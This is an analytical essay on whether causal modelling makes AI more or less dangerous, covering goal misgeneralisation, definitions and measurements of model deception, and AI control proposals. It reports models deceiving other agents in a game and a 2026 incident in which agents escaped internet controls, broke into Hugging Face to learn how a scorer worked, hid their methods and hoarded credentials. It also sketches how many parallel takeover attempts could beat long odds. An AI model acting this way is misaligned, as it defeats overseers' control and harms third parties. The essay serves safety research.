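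A machine trying to take control of people would have to predict the results of actions that no machine has tried. Suppose a program does better the longer it runs, and its records show that staff cut the power whenever an alarm sounds. The staff may be reacting to the alarm, in which case silencing it would keep the program running. Or they may be watching the same temperature gauge that sets off the alarm, in which case silencing the alarm would achieve nothing. The records fit both explanations, just as the table of coin results fits both model A and model B. Without a causal model, the program can only guess which is right. It also can't foresee how the staff will react to finding their alarm disabled, because that has never happened.

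Long plans make guessing much worse. If a plan has ten steps, all of them have to work, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chances are:

| Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole plan works |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A system that mostly guesses belongs near the top of the table, and its failed steps would often alert somebody. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine without causal models could take over by itself.

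But such a machine might get around this problem. People have written a great deal about frauds, coups and burglaries, so a language model can copy a plan instead of inventing one. Many attempts can also make up for poor guesses. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without any model of them, because there are so many bacteria that a few happen to survive. If 700 copies of a program each tried the plan in the top row once, independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 99 percent. This works only if the failures don't lead anyone to stop the remaining attempts. People routinely ignore failed attempts to break into computers, but they would not ignore hundreds of failed attempts to seize a government.

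### Misuse and missing explanations

The argument so far covers only a machine that acts alone, but people who use a machine can supply the causal knowledge themselves. A secret police force that wants to know who is likely to join a protest needs only associations, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder, such as patterns in phone records. The officers already know what arresting people does. A system with a causal model would be more useful to them, because it might predict which arrests would provoke more protest. So the lack of a causal model limits misuse a little but doesn't prevent it.

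A system without a causal model also can't explain well why things happen. If a bank's program refuses someone a loan, anyone with access to the program can rerun it with a higher income to see whether the decision changes. But the program may not be able to show what would make the customer more likely to repay, because that depends on causes outside the program. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jordan suggested that a second system could explain loan decisions by finding similar past applicants. These comparisons would give the customer some guidance, but they could mislead. Even if most of the successful applicants owned cars, buying a car wouldn't help the customer repay.

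The worst consequence for safety is that the bank doesn't know which associations the program relies on, so it can't tell which changes in the world will make the program fail.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Some failures under new conditions are harmless because the system stops doing anything useful, but others are worse. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe their experiment in which a program trained to reach a coin ran to the right-hand end of the level instead. They say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in new conditions scores badly on the reward its designers intended but still acts capably, as if pursuing a different reward.

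In another of their experiments, a program learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. After training, the researchers put a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze. The mouse went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. The reward had been correct in training, but it had not shown whether colour or shape mattered.

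They also examined the two parts of the coin program, one that chose moves and another that estimated how promising each situation was. The second part gave its highest scores to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the program ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

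When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for it. Random placement serves the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial, because it breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level. More levels of the old kind would not have helped. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general danger as a shift from training, where the true goal and its stand-in rarely call for different actions, to use, where they usually do. If they differ in only one training level in 1,000, a program with the wrong goal loses at most 0.1 percent of its reward, so training does little to correct it. If they later differ in nine levels out of ten, the program will fail most of the time.

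When a competent agent fails in this way, the result can be worse than if it had done nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could see its own score. It would have scored about zero by standing still.

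Another of their programs earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. Once it chopped well, it cleared almost the whole forest in most of its simulated worlds, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, it destroyed the forest permanently. This happened because the program didn't predict the effects of its chopping, not because it sought control.

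These are toy worlds, and in the real world people can usually stop a program that behaves like this. The damage depends on what the program controls and how quickly people notice. Such failures would therefore normally look more like industrial accidents than a takeover, although an accident in a power grid or a weapons system could still be terrible.

### Does deception need a causal model?

A system that people can stop easily would be more worrying if it could deceive them. Deceiving someone seems to require causal knowledge, because the liar has to predict how the other person will respond to the lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) holds that strategic deception requires awareness of one's situation, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want.

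In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues defined deception precisely using structural causal games, which are causal models in which some variables are the players' decisions and others are their payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and illustrates it with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It defends or retreats, and its enemy sees its choice and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy stays away, and 1 more for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

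In the equilibrium they describe, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army that defends gets 2 points. If it retreats, the enemy attacks and the army gets 1.

In Ward's definition, S deceives T about a claim when three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

"Believes" means that T acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false. The enemy believes that a weak army is strong, since it stays away but would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. The test for "intentionally" is whether a weak army would still defend if the enemy were certain to stay away. It would rather retreat and collect 3 points, so it defends only to keep the enemy away. The weak army therefore meets all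 three conditions.

These tests measure only behaviour, so a system can pass them with very little understanding. Sahbane and colleagues trained a simple program on this game by trial and error, and it learned to bluff. To do so, it only had to learn that defending keeps the enemy away.

Inventing a new bluff takes more knowledge. An army might have watched only honest armies, and seen the enemy always attack the weak ones, which retreated, and leave alone the strong ones, which defended. The enemy may have been reacting to the retreat, or it may have had scouts who told it which armies were weak. If a weak army bluffed by defending, it would earn 2 points against an enemy without scouts and nothing against an enemy with them, while an honest retreat would earn 1 either way. So the army should expect more points from bluffing only if it thinks the enemy probably has no scouts, and it can't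 tell that from what it has watched.

A system can repeat a successful lie without a model of the victim, but it needs one to predict whether a new lie will work on a new victim. Language models have at least been trained on many accounts of how lies succeed and fail.

### How often current models deceive

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested eight recent models in a game without telling them to deceive anyone. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent gets 2 points for being alone in one of them, or 1 point if two agents share it. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point, and only one agent knows which room it is. That agent behaved deceptively in 73 percent of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

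Casey and colleagues' definition is broader than Ward's because it also counts an agent that merely leaves others uninformed. The difference matters more for Grok 4.6, which mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, than for Claude Opus 5, which proposed the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its games.

When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. This suggests that most of the models adjust to what their listeners know. But the extra sentence may also have hinted that the informed agent should share what it knew. To test intention in Ward's sense, researchers could fix the other agents' choices in advance and see whether the model still recommended the death room. The models may also have treated deception as part of the game, as people do in poker, although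 telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

Evidence from other experiments has similar weaknesses. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025. They rated both strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", their label for evidence that supports a claim but has serious limitations, not an estimate of how likely the claim is. They doubted that the artificial settings predicted behaviour in real use, and couldn't rule out that models that seemed to deceive were only matching patterns in contrived prompts.

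### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did damage outside a laboratory game when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on very difficult tasks, with reduced safeguards, and the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

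METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, sent three people to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the test's published paper and inferred that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

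Pearl, who argued on Making Sense that language models won't lead to AGI, would not call these systems strong AI. The agents also didn't need the urge to dominate that he fears, because they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also found that some agents had put aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group, much as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. AI systems may therefore cause harm autonomously before anyone builds strong AI.

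The incident is much weaker evidence about systems without causal models, because these agents had them. Some of them experimented by deliberately risking or ending their own runs to find out how the scorer would react. Their mistake about the scorer is closer to what Pearl complains of, because they took their causal knowledge from a text that described a different version from the one in front of them. They then acted on that false belief for days with great skill, so a partly wrong causal model can be more dangerous than none.

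Many of the agents tried to hide from the automatic scorer how they had got their answers, but Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation* reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This fits the idea that such systems don't plan around human opposition, though the agents had met little of it. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. A security alert eventually led it to the agents. The investigators looked mainly at one week in July, so they can't say much about what happened before or after.

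### Capable and blind at once

Pearl's "blessing" depends on systems continuing to lack causal models while companies and the public stay enchanted with them, and these conditions may not last together. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with every change to its environment must contain a causal model. If real systems come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, few will be highly capable in unfamiliar settings without a causal model. AlphaFold is extremely capable and can't plan, but it does one familiar task.

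In the table of ten-step plans, an agent that gets each unfamiliar step right 60 percent of the time would finish a project about once in 165 attempts, and nobody would pay for it. At 95 percent it would finish three projects in five, and companies would want it badly. The same arithmetic applies to a ten-step plan for getting around its owners. The per-step success rates could differ, since an agent could be reliable at business projects and hopeless at deceiving its owners, but developers have no obvious way to raise one and hold down the other.

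A system that understands computers much better than people might be somewhat less dangerous for a while. It might break into a bank but fail to anticipate the police. The agents in July knew a lot about software and paid little attention to how people would respond. But this gap may not last long, since language models learn largely from what people write about one another, and the results from the game with the death room suggest that some models already adjust to what others know.

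Pearl could reply that a language model's causal knowledge all comes from human writing. That is a fair point about whether the model understands anything, but it makes little difference to the danger. A burglar can open a lock whether he worked out the mechanism himself or read about it in an accurate manual.

Developers also have good reasons to correct the failures of systems that lack causal models. A game-playing agent may head for the end of the level instead of the coin, and a credit model may not identify why a customer is unlikely to repay. If developers correct these failures by teaching the systems more about cause and effect, they will remove the limitation that Pearl thought might be keeping us safe.

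## Whether causal modelling would make AI safer and easier to explain

Developers who teach AI systems more about cause and effect have other aims besides extra capability. In 2019 Pearl named three obstacles to human-level AI: systems fail in new circumstances, they can't explain their decisions, and they don't understand how causes lead to effects. He claimed that causal modelling could overcome all three. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello, Bengio and colleagues argued that systems which learn the causes behind their data should cope better with new problems and need fewer examples.

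Neither paper is about human extinction, but both claims matter to people who fear a catastrophe. Anyone overseeing a powerful system would want it to behave in use as it did in tests, and to know why it did something.

### Mechanisms that stay the same

Schölkopf and colleagues rest their case on a principle they call independent causal mechanisms. It holds that a system consists of separate mechanisms, each producing one variable from its causes, and that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. Their example is altitude, A, and temperature, T, at weather stations. We can write the joint probability in two ways:

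P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

The first version goes from cause to effect, since altitude affects temperature. In an invented example, a high station in any country is cold 80 percent of the time and a low one 20 percent of the time.

| | Half the stations are high | A tenth of the stations are high |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a high station is cold | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that a cold station is high | 80% | 31% |

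Both rules work equally well in the mountainous country where a program learns them, but in a flat country the first still works while the second leads to many mistakes. Schölkopf and colleagues expect this to be typical. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a small change in the world usually alters only one or a few factors in the causal version of the formula, but many or all of them in other versions.

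The principle doesn't guarantee that any particular mechanism will last. A warming climate would change the first rule too. A causal model offers a way to work out which part needs updating. If the share of cold stations rises from 26 percent to 50 percent, somebody may have built more stations on mountains, or the climate may have cooled. The old rule still holds only in the first case. Pearl's 2019 paper makes the general point that a change in the associations is not enough to identify which mechanism changed.

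Prediction also often requires inferring causes from effects, against the arrows in a causal model. Doctors infer a disease from its symptoms, such as the specks in Jordan's ultrasound story. When the hospital bought a sharper machine, only the step from fetus to picture changed. A causal model would have let the geneticist identify which number was out of date, but only if somebody had included the machine in it.

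### Coloured digits

The best-known attempt to get this robustness from data alone is invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces it with cows and camels. A network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts may learn to recognise grass and sand, and will then fail on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80 percent of the cows stand on grass in one and 90 percent in the other, the difference is a clue that grass isn't what makes an animal a cow. Engineers usually lose this clue because they shuffle all their data together.

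IRM keeps the sources, or "environments", separate. One part of the network, Φ, turns a picture into features, and a second part, w, turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible second part for Φ in every environment at once.

In words, the network should predict well using only features that mean the same thing everywhere. This is hard to compute, so in practice IRM fixes the second part at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

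minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient ∇ measures how much the error in that environment would fall if w moved away from 1. It is zero in every environment when changing w would not lower the error in any of them. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

To test the idea, Arjovsky and colleagues took pictures of handwritten digits and gave 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so someone who judged by shape could be right at most 75 percent of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test.

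| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label was reversed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) mostly ignored colour, because a red digit had an 80 percent chance of having a particular label in the first training environment and a 90 percent chance in the second, so no single classifier based on colour was the best one for both.

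This works only if the training environments differ in the right way. In the coin experiment, "go right" was as stable in training as "get the coin", so IRM could not have told them apart. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved their guarantee only for linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the model. They tried and failed to extend the guarantee to nonlinear networks, the kind people use in practice.

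### Ordinary training on realistic tests

Two of the four people who wrote the IRM paper soon found that IRM did slightly worse on average than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven collections of images, training 45,900 networks. In one collection, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and sketches and then have to classify cartoons. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy and IRM 66.0. When settings were chosen in the same way for every method, none beat ordinary training by more than about one point.

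Even on the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0, averaged over the three choices of test environment. The likely reason is that engineers normally choose settings such as λ by picking whichever version does best on examples held back from the training environments. A network that relies on colour gets about 85 percent of those right, and one that relies on shape can't beat 75, so this procedure favours colour. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose each method's settings using examples from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training 58.5. But nobody has such examples in a truly new situation. The two researchers concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

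Others found faults in invariant risk minimization (IRM) itself. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows experimentally that the practical version fails most clearly when colour is the stable feature and shape the unstable one. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ordinary training scores 21.1 percent with the colours reversed, IRM 21.5 percent and the paper's proposed method 59.9 percent, so progress is possible.

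The evidence since then is mixed but leans towards ordinary training. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) claims the highest average accuracy among the methods it compares. Most new methods come with such claims, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that ordinary training, done carefully, beat the published results of their day. In a table in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), ordinary training scores 85.5 percent on the collection with the cartoons, IRM 83.5 and a 2025 method 86.5. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, accepts that existing methods don't consistently improve on ordinary training, and partly blames a mismatch between the structure they assume and the real world.

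*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), by Kostin, Jalaldoust, Bareinboim and colleagues, gives two reasons why ordinary training often does better than methods that use causal knowledge. The available data usually can't show which features are stable, and a model restricted to stable features may discard a lot of useful information.

Their example is a program that predicts skin cancer from its causes and two symptoms, and then has to work in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different there, and nobody knows whether the other does. Using only the causes is safe, but adding the second symptom is more accurate if it hasn't changed. A few diagnosed patients from the new population could show which model is better. The number needed depends on the gap in error between the two models, and it doubles when the gap halves.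 With fewer patients than that, no algorithm can reliably pick the better model.

Suppose the gap is wide, there are 20 features, and we want to get within 0.01 of the lowest possible error. Ignoring constant factors, learning from the new patients alone takes about 20/0.01, or 2,000, of them, and causal knowledge can cut this to about 20. Kostin and colleagues proved this only for linear models, and their result assumes plenty of data from the old population. They also show that big changes in the world tend to produce wide gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when a lot has changed.

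That is encouraging for people worried about powerful AI, because their concern is with big changes, such as the move from a supervised test to a position of real power. But nobody can collect labelled examples, equivalent to the few diagnosed patients, of how a system behaves once it can resist correction.

### From pixels to causes

In the skin cancer example, somebody had already listed the causes and symptoms. A camera records pixels, which don't cause one another. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that most research on causality starts with the variables given. They regard finding those variables as a central open problem, which they call causal representation learning.

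The difficulty is easy to see in a small case. Suppose that two independent quantities determine every picture in a collection, the height of an object, h, and the brightness of the lamp, b, and that both follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

m = (h + b)/√2 and n = (h − b)/√2

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and together they determine every picture just as well. The pictures alone can't show that h and b are the real causes and m and n are mixtures. Locatello and other colleagues proved more generally in 2019 that learning from unlabelled data can't recover the true factors without extra assumptions.

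Interventions help here, as they did with the coin models. If someone turns up the lamp, b changes and h doesn't, but m and n both change, so h and b are the better description by the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. This test works only if the person changed one thing at a time, and a video from the street doesn't come with a record of who changed what.

Experiments on real data are also difficult because tests for whether two variables are independent are unreliable when data is limited, and the right level of detail for the variables depends on the task. A doctor may need "blood pressure" as one variable, while a surgeon needs the pressure in each artery. Language offers a shortcut for choosing variables, since people have already named many of the causes that matter to them.

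### A refused loan

Pearl's second claim, about explanation, has the most practical use today. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that companies explain automated decisions with counterfactuals. The explanation for an applicant x is the most similar applicant x′ whom the program would have accepted:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "approve"

Take a lender whose program adds up a score: income in thousands of dollars, minus half of debt in thousands, plus two points for each year in the present job. It approves anyone with 50 or more. An applicant earns $44,000, owes $20,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 44 − 10 + 4 = 38. The lender can tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of $56,000, or after eight years in her job, but that paying off the whole debt would not have been enough. (Which of these counts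 as "most similar" depends on how the lender measures distance, and the lender chooses.)

These statements are true, and the lender can find them by rerunning the program with different inputs, without any knowledge of its interior.

The explanation can mislead her if she treats it as advice. She finds a new job that pays $58,000, more than the lender mentioned, and applies again. But her years in the job are back to zero, so she scores 58 − 10 + 0 = 48 and the lender refuses her again. With no years in the job, she needed $60,000. The program's formula treats income and years in the job as separate, but in her life one affects the other. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Schölkopf and Isabel Valera made this objection in 2021, arguing that good advice requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which the lender rarely has.

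Jordan would explain a loan decision by showing people similar past applicants, without explaining the model's inner workings. On Machine Learning Street Talk he suggested showing about 50 of them, some accepted and some refused, chosen by the lender's own network. He said that nobody refused a loan would want to see a circuit inside the network. He added that we can't explain most human choices either, and only need people to be fairly predictable.

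An advantage of this comparison is that the 50 are real people, so their records already reflect whatever links jobs, incomes and debts. She would see that successful people with new jobs earned $60,000 or more, which the counterfactual explanation missed. But the comparison can also mislead, as in the earlier example of applicants who happened to own cars. The lender could correct some of this by rerunning the program on her application with only that feature changed. A worse problem is that the comparison relies on the network's measure of similarity, so it will leave out anything important about her that the network leaves out.

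Both methods are weaker for a system that may cause a catastrophe. The action that worries people most is one that no system has taken before, so there may be no similar cases to show. Overseers could still rerun an agent with one fact changed. If the agent disables an alarm only when the alarm can lead to a shutdown, they have learned something about why it does so. But this requires a convincing copy of the situation, and agents increasingly notice when they are being tested.

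### When does a system have a reason to control something?

Tom Everitt, who later worked on the theorems about agents and causal models, has also used causal diagrams to look for such reasons before anyone builds the system. In a causal influence diagram, some nodes are ordinary variables, some are the agent's decisions and some are its payoffs. Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues published a definition of an incentive to control a variable in 2021. An agent that makes one decision has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if, when it acts optimally,

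E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

for some other decision d. Here U is the payoff, and U_{X_d} is what the payoff would be if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. This is a counterfactual, from the top rung of Pearl's ladder. It picks out how much of the payoff comes from the agent's effect on X.

One of their examples is a program that chooses posts for a social media feed. The diagram is small. An arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's later opinions, another from those opinions to clicks, and a third directly from the posts to clicks. The payoff is the number of clicks. With invented numbers:

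| Posts shown | User's opinions afterwards | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| calm | calm | 5 |
| angry | angry | 8 |
| angry | calm (if they had not shifted) | 4 |

The program does best by showing angry posts, which earn 8 clicks. If the user's opinions had been those that calm posts would produce, the angry posts would have earned only 4. Because the totals differ, the program has an incentive to control the user's opinions, even if no one gave it that goal.

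The diagram also suggests a fix, which is to reward the program for the clicks that designers predict from the user's original opinions. Angry posts are then worth 4 and calm ones 5, so the program shows calm posts. Everitt and colleagues proved that a program can have an incentive to change a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. The fix breaks this chain, so the program gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, though its posts may still do so.

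The analysis can fail if the diagram leaves out an arrow. If the company retrains its click predictor every night on real clicks, today's posts affect tomorrow's opinions, predictions and payoff, and the incentive returns over several days. The diagram also shows only what a perfect maximiser of the stated payoff would do, but the program that ran past the coin was maximising something else.

The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for the method. A correct diagram would have shown that the agents had nothing to gain by breaking in, but they acted on a false belief about the scorer. Designers therefore have to consider both the correct diagram and the one the agent believes is true. Still, drawing diagrams takes little effort, and the news feed example shows that it can reveal a problem before anyone writes code.

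### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to build AI that has no reward to pursue. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" as an alternative to increasingly autonomous agents. It is the most ambitious plan of this kind because the system would try to explain the whole world, including the people who write about it.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, summarises how a Scientist AI would be trained. Today's language models learn what a person would probably write next. A Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text, but with labels. Facts that people can check, such as proofs, program outputs and measurements, would be labelled as true. Everything else would be labelled "someone said this", and the system would have to explain why they said it, from their evidence, mistakes or motives. If many people write that the earth is flat, the best explanation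 is that they hold a false belief. The system would then answer questions with a probability and an indication of how far to trust that probability.

Bengio compares such a predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. It would first be used as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action will do harm, and software blocks the action if the chance is too high. The threshold would have to be chosen carefully. If agents take a million actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, as many as 100 harmful actions a day could get through on average. That might be acceptable if the harm is a rude email, but not if it is a failure at a power station.

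The guardrail has to predict what will happen if the agent takes an action. This is a question about intervention, the second rung of the ladder, so the guardrail is only as good as its causal model. It also has the same problem as the news feed. If training rewards it for forecasts that come true, and people act on its forecasts, it could be rewarded for self-fulfilling ones, such as a prediction of a bank run that starts one. To avoid this incentive, trainers would have to score the system only on facts its answers can't affect.

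The case that the plan would work is still mostly theoretical. Bengio told Goldman in January that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. In April he said he had not yet published the mathematics behind this, and that a paper on the guardrail was coming. LawZero, the non-profit he started in 2025 to do the work, planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones of the same size. It also planned to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

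LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions, but a model to match those of the leading companies would cost billions, so critics fear LawZero's work will come too late. Bengio believes the approach might produce more capable systems, so Wiblin also asked why the companies weren't already pursuing it. Bengio thought they were too busy competing through small improvements to their current methods. That may be true, but the developer of a worse method could give the same explanation. On timing, Bengio answered that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying makes the approach worth trying. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't show that the work will be done in time. The guardrail may be the most realistic part, because companies could add one to the agents they already have.

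A second objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone only has to ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. Bengio now intends to do this himself, but to include safety in the question. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of reaching the goal and a 20 percent chance of being safe, and plan B has 60 percent and 99 percent. If success and safety are independent, A has an 18 percent chance of being successful and safe, and B has 59 percent. The agent therefore picks B, but it would pick A if the question were only about success.

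Bengio accepts that a malicious person could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. If the mathematics holds up, his guarantee covers only harm the AI does on its own initiative. He now thinks people using AI to build a dictatorship may be a more likely disaster than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

### Who has the causal model

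In 2018 Pearl wrote that systems without a model of reality cannot be the basis for strong AI. If he is right, adding such a model to make a system safer also brings the strong AI he fears closer.

The conflict is sharper for some of these methods than for others. Designers use influence diagrams to analyse a machine, which learns nothing from them. A lender with a causal model of its customers' lives gives better advice, but its scoring program becomes no more powerful. IRM does change the machine. It would make a drone that recognises tanks more reliable in the snow as readily as it would improve a program that recognises tumours, but in both cases it would improve only classification.

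Scientist AI puts the causal model inside the machine and makes it as complete as possible. Bengio argues that this is safe because the machine would have no goals. He expects it to reason better than current models, so he can't also rely on its being weak. The secret police in the earlier example couldn't predict which arrests would provoke more protest, and an honest predictor with a good causal model could make that prediction for them. Bengio relies on political protections against this, namely international agreements and shared control over the most powerful systems.

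## Whether talk of extinction distracts from other work on AI

Bengio's plan needs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cooperation of governments. Many people who study the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs, think these harms deserve the money and attention more. They call talk of extinction a distraction, a charge that combines three independent claims: that such talk makes the public care less about present harms, that it draws laws and money away from them, and that it discourages young people from working on AI.

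### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued more fully than most that talk of extinction is a distraction, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many dangers, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so making extinction a global priority must take attention away from disinformation, surveillance and the effect of AI on workers. They objected to the Center for AI Safety's statement because it ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they didn't want research on extinction to stop.

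They also claimed that giving priority to extinction may get in the way of work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone doesn't support this asymmetry, because an hour that a legislator spends on facial recognition is also an hour not spent on extinction. The claim also requires that work on present harms makes extinction less likely. Richards and colleagues argue that it does, for example by saying that defences against today's AI scams are the best preparation for a superintelligence that manipulates people. But they concede that research on extinction can bring immediate benefits too, such as ways to detect manipulation by AI, so work on each problem can help with the other.

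Their better argument is that some policies conflict no matter how much attention each problem gets. Limits on publishing AI models might keep people from misusing a dangerous one, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to examine models and for small firms to compete with large ones.

### Whether the public stops caring about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT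 rewrite actual headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | first | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
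| | third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | first | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would matter | second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with a threshold of 5 percent, about three or four would pass by luck even if none were true. The adjusted figures allow for this.

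If extinction headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one did, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, and the drop just missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. The drop in the second experiment may have been chance, or the effect may differ between countries, since half of the people in that experiment were British.

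This is good evidence about how a few headlines affect people's opinions, but it doesn't test very well whether attention is finite. Someone can rate both dangers at 8 out of 10, because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. Asking people to divide $100 between the two would make them choose. The experiment also doesn't measure what editors do, and they may drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction. Nobody knows whether years of such headlines have the same effect as five headlines.

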